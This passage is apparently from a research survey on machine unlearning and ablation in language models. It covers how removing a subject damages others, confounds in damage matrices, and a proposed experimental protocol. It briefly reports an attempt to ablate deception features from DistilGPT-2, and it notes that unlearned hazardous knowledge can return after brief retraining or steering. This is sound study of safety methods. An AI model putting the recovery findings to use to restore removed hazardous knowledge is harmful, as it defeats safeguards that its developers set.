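Removing neurons separates languages well but academic subjects poorly. Unlearning might work better for subjects because it doesn't require finding the right neurons first. The experimenter supplies text about the subject, and training changes the model's weights to make it worse at that text. The side effects therefore depend on how the training method determines those changes, which varies greatly among the common methods.

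### Three ways to make a model forget

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the next token of a passage less likely. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, each step pushes that token's score down with a strength proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on text the model has already forgotten, and it eventually ruins the whole model unless someone stops it. Gradient difference, the common recipe described earlier, adds a retain set to gradient ascent.

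Preference-based methods ease off as the model forgets. They adapt a technique for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the rejected answer, which is the text to forget. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, give its loss as the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ),

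where r is the probability the model now gives the answer divided by the probability it gave originally, and β is a constant. Differentiating this shows that each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2rᵝ ÷ (1 + rᵝ). The multiplier starts at 1. With β = 1, it drops to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also supplies a preferred answer, such as "I don't know".

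RMU, which works on the activations at one chosen layer, minimises

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original, u is a random direction of length one, c sets how far along it the target lies, and α sets how strongly to protect the retain set. If training succeeds completely, every token of the forget text ends up at the same point, and the later layers can't tell one from another. Asked for the occupations of two parents, the model would have to give the same answer for both or no answer at all, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that sets the target's length in proportion to the original activation's, so that nobody has to tune c for each layer.

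What collateral damage can reveal depends on the unlearning method. Under gradient ascent or NPO, the model gets worse at an untargeted subject if its predictions on that subject rely on the weights that changed. Under RMU, it gets worse if the subject's activations at the chosen layer are so similar to those of the forget text that the altered weights divert them too. Damage from RMU is therefore mainly evidence that the activations are similar at that one layer.

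### A hundred forget sets

Su and colleagues used a clustering program to sort Wikipedia passages into ten subjects, then built ten forget sets of 50 passages for each subject. They unlearned each of the 100 sets from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5-7B using the algorithms gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own predictions with the correct token's score lowered. The settings stayed the same throughout, so for a given model and algorithm, only the text varied.

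The table shows the average results for gradient ascent on Llama. The middle column is calculated from those averages, for example log 3.80 ÷ log 5.20. The average of the individual collateral damage ratios could be different, because a few passages with enormous rises in perplexity strongly affect the averages.

| Tested text | Perplexity multiplied by | Ratio implied by the averages | Accuracy before and after |
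|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 5.20 | 1 | 61.4% → 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 0.81 | 57.9% → 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 0.54 | 59.0% → 56.2% |

Damage to other subjects was more than half as large as damage to the target. Most of this is probably general breakage, since gradient ascent had no retain set to preserve the model's other abilities. If we treat the whole rise on other subjects as breakage and subtract it from the other two rises, the ratio of same-subject damage to target damage drops from 0.81 to 0.59. Some of the damage therefore seems specific to the subject. For both models and all three algorithms, damage was largest on the target, smaller on the same subject, and smallest on other subjects.

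The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions about the passages, which the models had to answer from memory. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the target, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. The order is the same as for perplexity, but the result is less impressive. The drop was only 0.7 points larger on the same subject than on other subjects, and this difference could easily be chance unless the test was very large. Su and colleagues ran this check for only one combination of model and algorithm.

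They also averaged the results into ten-by-ten matrices of damage between subjects, for NPO and UNDIAL on Llama. Values on the diagonal, where the removed and tested subjects match, were consistently higher than the rest. Removing some subjects did more damage than removing others, and some subjects were damaged more than others regardless of which was removed. The values are raw rises in perplexity, so a subject that appears to do widespread damage may simply have been removed more strongly. There is no such matrix for gradient ascent, which did far more damage than these two algorithms.

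### Damage that the text alone predicts

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the collateral damage ratio before any unlearning. They described each pair of forget set and test set with 80 numbers, such as passage lengths, variety of vocabulary, and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings (lists of numbers, produced here by a small separate model, that summarise a text's meaning). They tested the predictions on one subject at a time, using a statistical model fitted to the forget sets on all the other subjects. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best predictor accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in damage (R² = 0.82).

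This makes it harder to learn about a network from its damage matrix. The predictor had no access to Llama's weights or activations, but it could have approximated the matrix fairly well. If performance on similar texts declines together, most of the matrix may reflect only how similar the texts are.

The damage may still depend on shared structure. Training could lead a network to process similar texts with the same weights, and changing those weights to remove one text could then damage performance on the others. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) analyzes linear regression, a simple case where similarity and sharing are the same thing because the features are fixed. When gradient ascent removes one example, the loss on a retained example is higher than it would be in a model retrained without the removed example. The excess is roughly proportional to the square of the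 overlap between the two examples' features, so half the overlap gives about a quarter of the excess. A language model learns its own features, so it could in principle process two similar texts separately or two dissimilar ones together.

Dolgova and Stich also found this pattern in image classifiers. After a network unlearned the handwritten digit 9, it lost more accuracy on digits whose internal representations were closer to those of 9. They compared it with a model retrained without the forgotten data, which matters because some losses would occur even if the network had never seen that data. Su and colleagues could compare only with the original model, since retraining Llama is far too expensive. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that language models lose more on retained examples that are closer to the forget set in the model's representations.

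The best R² for predictions ranged from 0.53 to 0.87 across combinations of model and algorithm, and from 0.58 to 0.89 on a tenth subject left out of the fitting. Part of a predictor's score could also come from learning which test sets are fragile, because the procedure holds out forget sets. In a check on Llama, the distance and similarity between average embeddings ranked the damage as well as all 80 numbers did for UNDIAL, but less well for gradient ascent (a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.54) and NPO (0.35 against 0.56).

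Similarity doesn't always predict damage. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) examined what a small model, OLMo-1B, forgot as it learned new tasks. Neither the similarity of the texts nor the similarity of the model's internal representations of them predicted the forgetting, with correlations below 0.1. The study involved ordinary training rather than unlearning, and it measured forgetting on single examples, which are noisier than sets of 50 passages. It still suggests that Su and colleagues' result for unlearning could have turned out otherwise.

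The most informative part of a damage matrix may therefore be the damage left after subtracting what text similarity predicts. If unlearning either of two subjects damages the other much more than their text similarity predicts, and this happens again with a second unlearning algorithm, text similarity alone doesn't explain the damage.

### From influenza to lists of films

Su and colleagues sorted collateral damage into only two categories, the same subject and other subjects. Rinberg and colleagues measured it over a much longer range of distances from the unlearned subject. Their benchmark starts with the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, an exam on hazardous biology, from which a language model extracted 584 topics. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. Many articles are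 close to several topics, so the benchmark has only 352,961 distinct questions.

The ten closest neighbours of "Influenza B virus" include other influenza viruses. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250th and 500th, and a database program and lists of films rank lower. The ranking is imperfect, since the neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange include an album of the same name and the blood orange.

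Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, each made with a different method, including RMU and gradient difference. All eight lost the most accuracy close to the target subject, and in nearly all of them accuracy rose with distance from it. The rise was smooth under ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject. Accuracy stayed far below the original model's at every distance under gradient difference and under TAR, which is designed to resist later retraining.

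Accuracy also fell much further on the original exam questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues suspect that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that unlearning suppresses sentence templates more than key facts. If so, some of the apparent overlap in knowledge in a damage matrix may come from similar phrasing.

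The answer key could also distort the differences between methods. The correct answer is B or C for about 82 per cent of the questions, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score 44 per cent if it always chose C but only 8 per cent if it always chose D. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't affect their comparisons, because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change which letter a model favours when guessing, and methods that break a model in different ways might well change it. Shuffling the answers would remove the problem.

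### A property of the method or of the models?

The eight methods produced different damage curves. Rinberg and colleagues then compared the curves for ELM on Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and for RMU on Llama 3 and Zephyr. For each method, the curves had nearly the same shape and height in every model. The researchers conclude that the curve is a property of the method. If so, we can't learn anything about a model from its curve.

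The evidence for this is fairly limited. Six of the eight methods have curves for only one model. Even ELM has been tried on only four, and since one of them, Zephyr, is a version of Mistral with further training, the effective number is closer to three.

The curves may also match because the models have similar structure. Developers train their models on much the same web pages, so all four models could have come to store virology close to immunology and far from film. If damage does reveal structure, applying the same method to four similarly structured models should produce similar curves. In their conclusion, Rinberg and colleagues suggest studying whether the stable curves correspond to a shared computational structure.

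A curve can't show which of these readings is right, because it averages over all topics at the same distance. Suppose immunology and genetics are equally far from virology. In one hypothetical model, removing virology lowers the immunology score by 10 points and the genetics score by 2. In another, the losses are reversed. Both curves show an average loss of 6 points at that distance, even though the models are organised quite differently.

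A better test would compare the damage across individual pairs of subjects, using several unlearning methods on several models at the same degree of forgetting. If the most damaged pairs differed only between models, the pattern would have to come from the models, and if they differed only between methods, it would come from the methods. If the same pairs were damaged in every case, the cause could be either similar structure or similar texts, and separating those would take models that differ in how much structure their subjects share.

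### The same facts in other languages

Farashah and colleagues ran part of this test, comparing three methods pair by pair in only one model. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, facts about 200 invented authors in ten languages. They then made the model unlearn two of the authors in one language and tested it in all ten. Forgetting that spreads between languages raises the same question of whether two capabilities share structure, although it isn't collateral damage in the usual sense, because it is often desirable for a model that unlearns a fact in English to lose it in French too.

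The table shows part of the results for unlearning in English. A value of 0.25 means that the model gave the forgotten answers a quarter of their earlier probability. Syntactic distance comes from a database of grammatical features.

| Tested language | Syntactic distance from English | Probability left, gradient difference | Probability left, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
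| Indonesian | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Hebrew | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Korean | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

NPO caused much less forgetting, but it affected these languages in almost the same order. Across all the language pairs, the results of any two of the three methods had a correlation between 0.77 and 0.92. These figures would be somewhat too high if they included pairs where the unlearned and tested languages are the same, since every method works best there. Even so, they complicate the claim that the method determines the damage. In this case, the method seems to determine how far forgetting spreads, but which languages it reaches seems to depend on something about the languages or the way Aya represents them.

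Syntactic distance predicted the spread better than distance between sound inventories or between phonological features. The correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, so syntactic distance accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the variation. Korean and Hindi are about equally far from English by this measure, yet unlearning removed most of the facts in Korean and few in Hindi.

The spread was also asymmetric. With a version of gradient difference that penalises changes in the model's other predictions, unlearning in English left 0.38 of the probability in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left only 0.20 in English. Damage to ordinary text spread differently, and in four of the ten runs perplexity rose most in a language other than the unlearned one. Unlearning the facts in French, for example, raised perplexity most in Indonesian.

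Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used a more revealing design, in which the model learned the facts in only one language. After learning them in Turkish, Qwen2.5-7B scored 99 out of 100 on Turkish questions about the authors to be forgotten, but only 11 on English ones. Unlearning the facts in English nevertheless lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. The model had hardly any English performance to lose, so training on the English questions must have affected something that the Turkish answers relied on.

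The link between Turkish and English may have been quite superficial. They use the same alphabet, so an author's name probably looks much the same in both, and the model could have learned to say "I don't know" whenever it saw the name. Unlearning in Chinese or Russian, which use other scripts, lowered the Turkish score by only 17 and 16 points respectively. Xiang and colleagues found that both script and language family mattered, and that damage spread most between languages that share both.

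They had also measured sharing before the unlearning, by asking questions in one language and telling the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts. If this raised the score, the model must have been able to retrieve knowledge that it couldn't express in the language of the question. Damage also spread more between pairs of languages with larger gains (a correlation of 0.50). This is better evidence for shared structure than a similarity between texts, because it depends on what the model can do, although a shared script could increase both the gain and the spread.

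The structure that the languages share may still be a way of suppressing answers. Unlearning mostly changed the later layers, and Xiang and colleagues recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma by adjusting the activations along a single direction, computed from data on other authors. In that case, a map of the spread would show which languages respond to the same suppression, and the facts would still be in the model.

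### Tasks that are easy to lose

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, found that damage can depend much more on the tested task than on the removed one. The explanations above for a large value in a damage matrix concern the relationship between two subjects instead. The study trained Llama 2 7B to do well on a task, then trained it on the same questions with random answers. It repeated this for 21 two-choice tasks and tested how training on random answers to one task affected performance on the others.

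Models trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions accurately, but they began to guess on entailment questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. Models easily lost entailment and similar language tasks whichever task supplied the random answers, so this result doesn't show that entailment depends on science. Common-sense reasoning was harder to remove. Accuracy on many tasks fell more after training on random answers to other tasks than after training on random answers to the task itself.

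The model tended to lose tasks on which it had been less confident, perhaps because a small change can flip an answer that was barely ahead. It also tended to lose tasks whose questions produced similar activations. Both relationships were weak, and task difficulty didn't explain which tasks were fragile. The pattern of fragile and robust tasks was broadly similar in GPT-J and the much smaller GPT-2, so it isn't peculiar to Llama.

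Random answers may teach a model to ignore questions in a certain format, which is a strange way to remove a skill, and other methods might give less extreme results. But Su and colleagues' matrices also had fragile columns, for subjects that lost more than others whatever was removed. Comparing each cell with the average for its column corrects for this. If entailment falls 40 points on average whichever task is removed, a 42-point fall after removing science is almost no evidence of a specific link between the two. Rows need the same correction, because some removals do more damage to everything.

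### Holes that standard exams miss

A damage matrix can also miss serious damage if its tests are too broad. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They found such questions in two ways, and the two sets of results need to be interpreted differently.

For the first set, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If the forgotten text explained how to mix an explosive, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. After filtering, 161 questions remained for three of the methods. With one of these methods, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on a retain set, 75.2 per cent of the model's answers received the lowest possible grade, compared with none before unlearning. For a version of NPO, the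 figure was 31.7 per cent. These percentages are fair estimates of the damage near the forget set's vocabulary, since the questions were not chosen for the models' failure to answer them.

For the second set, Ko and colleagues trained another language model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept only those that earned the highest reward. For RMU, filtering reduced 1,627 such questions to 75, and the unlearned model gave the worst grade of answer to 98.7 per cent of those 75. This figure shows that the holes exist and that a search can find them, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the questions were selected for the model's failure on them.

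Neither kind of damage had much effect on standard exam scores. RMU lowered the model's MMLU score only from 58.5 to 57.4 per cent, but the unlearned model couldn't give a coherent answer to a question about how virology relates to other sciences. The exam format probably explains part of the difference, since a model can pick the right option from four without being able to write a sensible paragraph. A damage matrix based only on multiple-choice exams could have a near-zero entry where a user would notice a serious loss.

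The obvious remedy is to add the failed questions to the retain set and unlearn again. Ko and colleagues did this three times with another method, LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers. The failure rate on the keyword questions went from 38.5 per cent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6, and each new search found many new failures. The harmful content to be removed stayed the same, so changes in what it shared with the rest of the original model can't explain these swings.

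Dolgova and Stich's analysis suggests why protection is so patchy. In their simplified classifier, training on the full retain set can repair every retained example and still leave errors on new examples that overlap with the forgotten ones. A test on the retain set would miss those errors. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found the same problem when a model unlearned the Challenger disaster. The model appeared to have kept its other knowledge when tested on the questions used to protect it, but new questions revealed considerable losses. The new questions ranged from close to distant topics, and some resembled the forgotten ones only in wording.

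## What else can produce the same pattern of damage?

If someone removes virology from a model and its immunology score falls by 20 points, shared structure could explain the fall. So could an immunology test on which almost any damage to the model lowers the score, or a retain set with no immunology in it. Other effects hide shared structure. Experimenters can check for most of these effects by changing one detail of the removal and measuring again.

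### Tasks that fail under any damage

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight models without aiming at any particular skill. They added noise to the weights, zeroed random weights, silenced random neurons and deleted random layers. They also applied three standard compression methods, then tested the models on 16 short-answer tasks.

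The tasks failed in nearly the same order each time. Within a model, the orders under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. The orders under compression and random damage had a median correlation of 0.875, even though compression methods use sample text to decide what to remove.

Most of the results fitted a formula in which a task keeps about e^(−nh) of its above-chance score after damage of strength h, where n is the task's fragility. In an invented example, damage of strength 0.3 leaves 86 per cent of the score on a task with n = 0.5, but only 55 per cent on a task with n = 2. If the damage came from removing virology, the second task would look closely linked to virology when it was only more fragile. This is the same resource artefact, except that each task has its own curve.

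Subtracting each column's average only partly corrects for fragility, because the gap between the two tasks depends on the strength of the damage. At a strength of 0.1, the tasks keep 95 and 82 per cent, a gap of 13 points instead of 31. A better control is to measure each task's whole curve under random damage, estimate the strength of the real removal from a few unrelated tasks, and compare each cell with the value on that task's curve at the estimated strength.

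Wang and Bagci tested this approach on compressed models. They estimated the strength from four tasks, then predicted accuracy on the other twelve with a median error of 11 to 12 percentage points. When they instead assumed that every task lost the same fraction, the error was 20 to 21 points. Two runs of the same random damage differed by about 12 points, so an unexpected loss of ten points in a single run could easily be noise.

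Fragility depended partly on how far the intact model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one, and partly on the answer format. Writing an answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, and writing it twice, separated by a comma, was eight times as fragile. The columns of a damage matrix should therefore use the same format. Wang and Bagci could recompute 13 published fragility rankings. When they corrected for guessing or compared tasks within one format, nine of the rankings shrank, vanished or reversed.

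The shared order didn't hold reliably for long answers, such as code and step-by-step reasoning. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) also reports large differences between pruning methods. With 30 per cent of the weights left, Gemma 3 4B's loss on maths rose by 20.6 when pruning removed the smallest weights, but by only 2.1 under Wanda, a method that also considers how active each weight's input is. Wanda even improved question answering at settings where the simpler method did not. The random removals should therefore use the same method as the real ones.

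Matching random removals only by the number of parts is too lenient a control. Li and Subramani found sets of attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered much more to a task than random sets of the same size. But ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's set. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 heads and blocks were in the sets for all six tasks, which ranged from addition to science questions. Damage from removing parts that every task needs is weak evidence of a specific link between any two tasks. A stricter control matches the random removal by the total harm it does to ordinary text, as Cui and colleagues suggested for their multilingual lesions.

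### Replacement values the network never meets

When an experimenter ablates a part, later layers still receive some value in place of its output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablation can cause harm. Deletion removes information that the part carried about the text, and only this kind of harm shows that a task relied on the part. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the network process the text as if it were a different text, or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

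| Type of ablation | What replaces the part's output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Zero may be far from any normal value |
| Mean | The part's average over a set of texts | The average may lie between normal values |
| Resample | The part's output on another random text | It carries information about the wrong text |
| Counterfactual | The part's output on a matched text with key details changed | Someone has to design the pairs |
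| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm on the tested task | It takes a separate search |

Li and Janson compared these methods in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model supplies the recipient's name. For the median head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation substitutes a constant, which carries no information about the particular text, so it deletes as much information as the other three. Their extra damage must come from spoofing, which typically accounted for at least two thirds of the damage under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation.

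The effect of mean ablation also depends on which texts are averaged. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across those texts. If a neuron's average comes entirely from French text, the ablated neuron can still signal that the text is French. An average over many languages would remove that signal. Two laboratories could therefore both report mean ablation of the same neurons but have deleted different information.

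Optimal ablation avoids much of the spoofing but takes a lot of computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average and adjusts it for up to 1,000 training steps to minimise the loss on a task. The best constant depends on the task being tested, so a damage matrix would need a separate constant for every cell, not just for every row.

A matrix's pattern can be more stable than the size of its entries. When Li and Subramani set activations to their averages instead of to zero, the drops in accuracy had a correlation with the zero-ablation results of 0.97 for heads and blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. For one of their two ways of choosing neurons, the average gap between the damage from removing a task's own neurons and from removing other tasks' neurons widened from 29.4 to 36.1 points. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend much on the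 choice between zero and mean ablation, but both involve spoofing, so their agreement doesn't rule out spoofing as a cause.

### Backups that hide the loss

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model could make another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which had seemed a likely reason for a network to keep spare copies.

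*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens.

Perhaps 30 per cent of the network's compensation for a removed head came from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies whatever is left. The result also depends on what value replaces the head's output, and replacing a helpful head's output with zero sometimes even raised the right answer's score.

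In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage backup heads can hide in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about two people. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name, but ablating them lowered its lead over the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the total damage was 0.85 instead of 0.28.

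Such backups could hide sharing in a damage matrix, as they did in Chater's example of writing and picking fruit. The Shapley value can reveal the backups, but computing it requires testing a great many combinations.

Gong and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them missing, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the backups ranked no better than chance, so the backups were responding to the loss of the main heads rather than to damage in general.

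The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The method's scores and the measured repair had the same direction in 11 of 12 cases, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a list of the main heads, which nobody has for a subject as broad as virology.

A simpler check is to hold later parts at their original outputs after the ablation and see whether damage appears in a cell that was near zero. Holding parts fixed can create unusual combinations of activations, so this check also needs a random control. In GPT-2 Small, fixing the eight heads that the method selected removed 0.90 of the lead, while fixing eight random heads removed 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

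### Knowledge that the model can no longer express

Unlearning can stop a model from giving an answer without deleting the knowledge behind it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* by briefly retraining models after unlearning. The table shows Yi-6B's percentage accuracy after 100 successive requests to forget material. The unlearning method trained the model on random labels instead of the correct ones, with either small or large training steps.

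| Training steps | Tested text | Original | After unlearning | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Forget set | 78.9 | 0.4 | 80.5 |
| Small | Retain set | 65.5 | 0.7 | 65.3 |
| Large | Forget set | 78.9 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Large | Retain set | 65.5 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

Both unlearned models looked completely broken, but only the one trained with small steps recovered. It lost about 65 points on text it was supposed to keep, then regained nearly all of them. In a damage matrix, this temporary loss would look like extensive sharing between the text to be forgotten and the text to be kept.

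Xu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations. They measured the angle between each layer's main direction of variation before and after unlearning, and how far the average activation had moved along that direction. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly a layer arranges a set of texts relative to one another before and after unlearning, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

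After gentle unlearning, these measures stayed close to their original values or returned to them during retraining. After harsh unlearning, they changed in many layers and didn't recover. The paper's explanation is that small weight changes near the output can ruin the predictions while leaving earlier layers largely intact. Two unrelated subjects could then fail together only because both depend on the same final layers.

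These internal measures are too coarse to show that a particular fact has survived, since one fact hardly affects a layer's main direction of variation. Retraining can also teach the model something new. In some runs, accuracy on the forget set reached 83.8 per cent, about five points above its original level. But the internal measures recovered about as well after retraining on unrelated text, which is better evidence that much of the original structure was still there.

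An experimenter can distinguish blocked answers from deeper damage by recording the activations for each tested subject and giving every altered model the same brief training on unrelated text. If a loss in performance disappears after this training, it is poor evidence that the removal destroyed structure the two subjects shared. The text should differ from the forget set in form as well as topic, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that similar sentence structure can bring back forgotten content even when the topics don't overlap.

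### What the retain set protects

Training on a retain set helps preserve some abilities, so the damage map partly reflects what the experimenter chose to protect. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a small Llama model answered 51.1 per cent of questions about other things correctly before unlearning the Challenger disaster. Gradient difference lowered this to 23.8 per cent with a narrow set of training questions, but only to 45.2 per cent with a broader one. The two sets differed in the questions to be forgotten as well as those to be kept, so the retain set may not explain the whole difference. With NPO, the two sets gave almost the same result.

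After narrow training with RMU, some of the damage came from a single word. The model's answers broke down whenever a question on any topic contained "Challenger" with a capital letter, but not when it contained "challenger". The word had appeared only in the text to be forgotten. If a damage matrix had included oceanography, questions about Challenger Deep, the deepest point in the ocean, could have triggered the same failure and made oceanography appear to share structure with space flight.

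The best retain set may be questions with a sentence structure similar to the unlearned ones, rather than questions on related subjects. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that unlearning facts about a person or other entity did the most harm to questions with similar structure. Using these questions as the retain set protected them, and protected other kinds of question at least as well as the alternative retain sets did.

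Even an arbitrary change to the retain set can affect the result. *RA²* (2026) unlearned hazardous knowledge using a retain set of 500 general passages or smaller subsets of them. Accuracy on one test of a neighbouring subject was 42 per cent with all 500 passages and 52 per cent with either 100 or 25. Accuracy on MMLU hardly differed among the three runs. A ten-point difference in a neighbouring subject could therefore come from the choice of passages.

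Better unlearning methods will make damage a less reliable measure of shared structure. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes sampling retained examples more often when their representations are close to those of the forget set. This should protect the examples most at risk, but it would also reduce damage where sharing is probably greatest.

Using no retain set would avoid this problem, but gradient ascent may then damage everything. It is more practical to repeat each removal with several retain sets, none of which covers the tested subject or closely resembles its questions. If the damage in a cell is large with one retain set and small with the others, it mainly reflects the choice of retain set.

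### Training after the lesion

Retraining can also cause damage. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million weights. Each cycle involved identifying the features most associated with false statements, removing up to 50 of them, and then training the model on false statements to see whether the behaviour came back. Over ten cycles, a deception score fell sharply after each removal and recovered during each round of training. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

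Kapelko's experiment provides very little evidence for the conclusion that deception is entangled with general language ability. Most of the rise in perplexity happened while the tiny model was being trained repeatedly on 1,000 false statements, which would probably harm its general language ability even if nobody had removed anything. The experiment had no control with random features. Its deception score measured how strongly certain features responded to false statements, rather than how often the model produced such statements.

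A failed early version of the experiment is more informative about reorganisation. Kapelko first removed the same features in every cycle, and perplexity reached 120 after the first round of training, probably because training had changed the model's internal representations and the old list of features no longer matched them. A map of which parts matter may be out of date after even brief training. Bullinaria and Chater had seen retraining create and reverse dissociations in much smaller networks.

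For ablation, the simplest control is to measure the damage before any further training. If the experiment requires further training, it also needs two control copies of the network, one trained the same way without a lesion and one trained the same way after a random lesion. Unlearning removes the capability through training, so it doesn't allow a clean measurement before training, but a copy trained only on the retain set shows how much that training changes by itself.

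### A protocol for one damage matrix

1. Write all the test questions in the same answer format and correct the scores for guessing. Damage copies of the intact model at random, at several strengths, to obtain a curve for each task.
2. Remove every capability to the same degree of forgetting. Match each removal with several random ones of the same kind that do equal harm to ordinary text.
3. For ablation, compare mean and optimal replacement values before any retraining. Then hold later parts at their original outputs to look for sharing that backups have hidden.
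4. For unlearning, use at least three retain sets that leave out the tested subject, and train one copy on each retain set alone.
5. Record the activations for each tested subject, then give every altered model and every control the same brief training on unrelated text, and test again.
6. Estimate each removal's strength from a few unrelated tasks, and subtract the loss that each curve predicts at that strength. Keep a cell only if the excess is larger than under the random removals and appears again in a fresh run.

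The fresh run matters because, in a matrix as large as Han and colleagues', a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would flag about 21 cells by chance.

With ten capabilities, three retain sets and three repeats, step 4 takes 90 unlearning runs for each method, not counting the controls. This is feasible, since Su and colleagues ran 600.

In an invented example, unlearning virology lowers a model's above-chance score on immunology by 50 per cent. Immunology's curve predicts a loss of 30 per cent at that strength, so the excess is 20 points. With two other retain sets, the excess is 14 and 12 points. Brief training on unrelated text reduces the smallest excess from 12 points to 9. None of the random removals produces an excess above 6 points. Only about 9 of the original 50 points would then support the claim that virology and immunology share structure.

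## Does changing the amount of sharing change the damage?

Controls can rule out other causes of collateral damage, but they don't show that shared structure causes any of it. Testing that requires changing how much two subjects share inside a model, while keeping the texts and the unlearning method the same, and seeing whether the damage changes. Wybitul and colleagues ran this experiment in 2026. Earlier researchers had mostly changed the texts or the unlearning method, partly because the direct test requires a way to set the amount of sharing.

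### Harder and easier forget sets

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, kept the model fixed and varied what it had to forget. They worked with image classifiers and recorded each training image's activations just before the final layer. Their entanglement score is

(variance within the forget set + variance within the retain set) ÷ average squared distance of the two sets' means from the overall mean.

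Suppose each activation is a single number, the two sets are equally large, and each has a variance of 1. If their means are 2 apart, each lies 1 from the overall mean, and the score is 2 ÷ 1² = 2. If their means are 4 apart, each lies 2 from the overall mean, and the score is 2 ÷ 2² = 0.5. A higher score means the sets overlap more.

Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores. All the unlearning algorithms did worse on the high-scoring sets than on the low-scoring ones. Algorithms that train the network on wrong labels did especially badly, perhaps because pushing one image towards a wrong label also pushes similar retained images towards it. But the images in the forget sets may have differed in more than their overlap with the retained images. For example, some sets may have contained more images that the network had memorised, which the same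 study found were harder to unlearn.

### Reserving weights for biology

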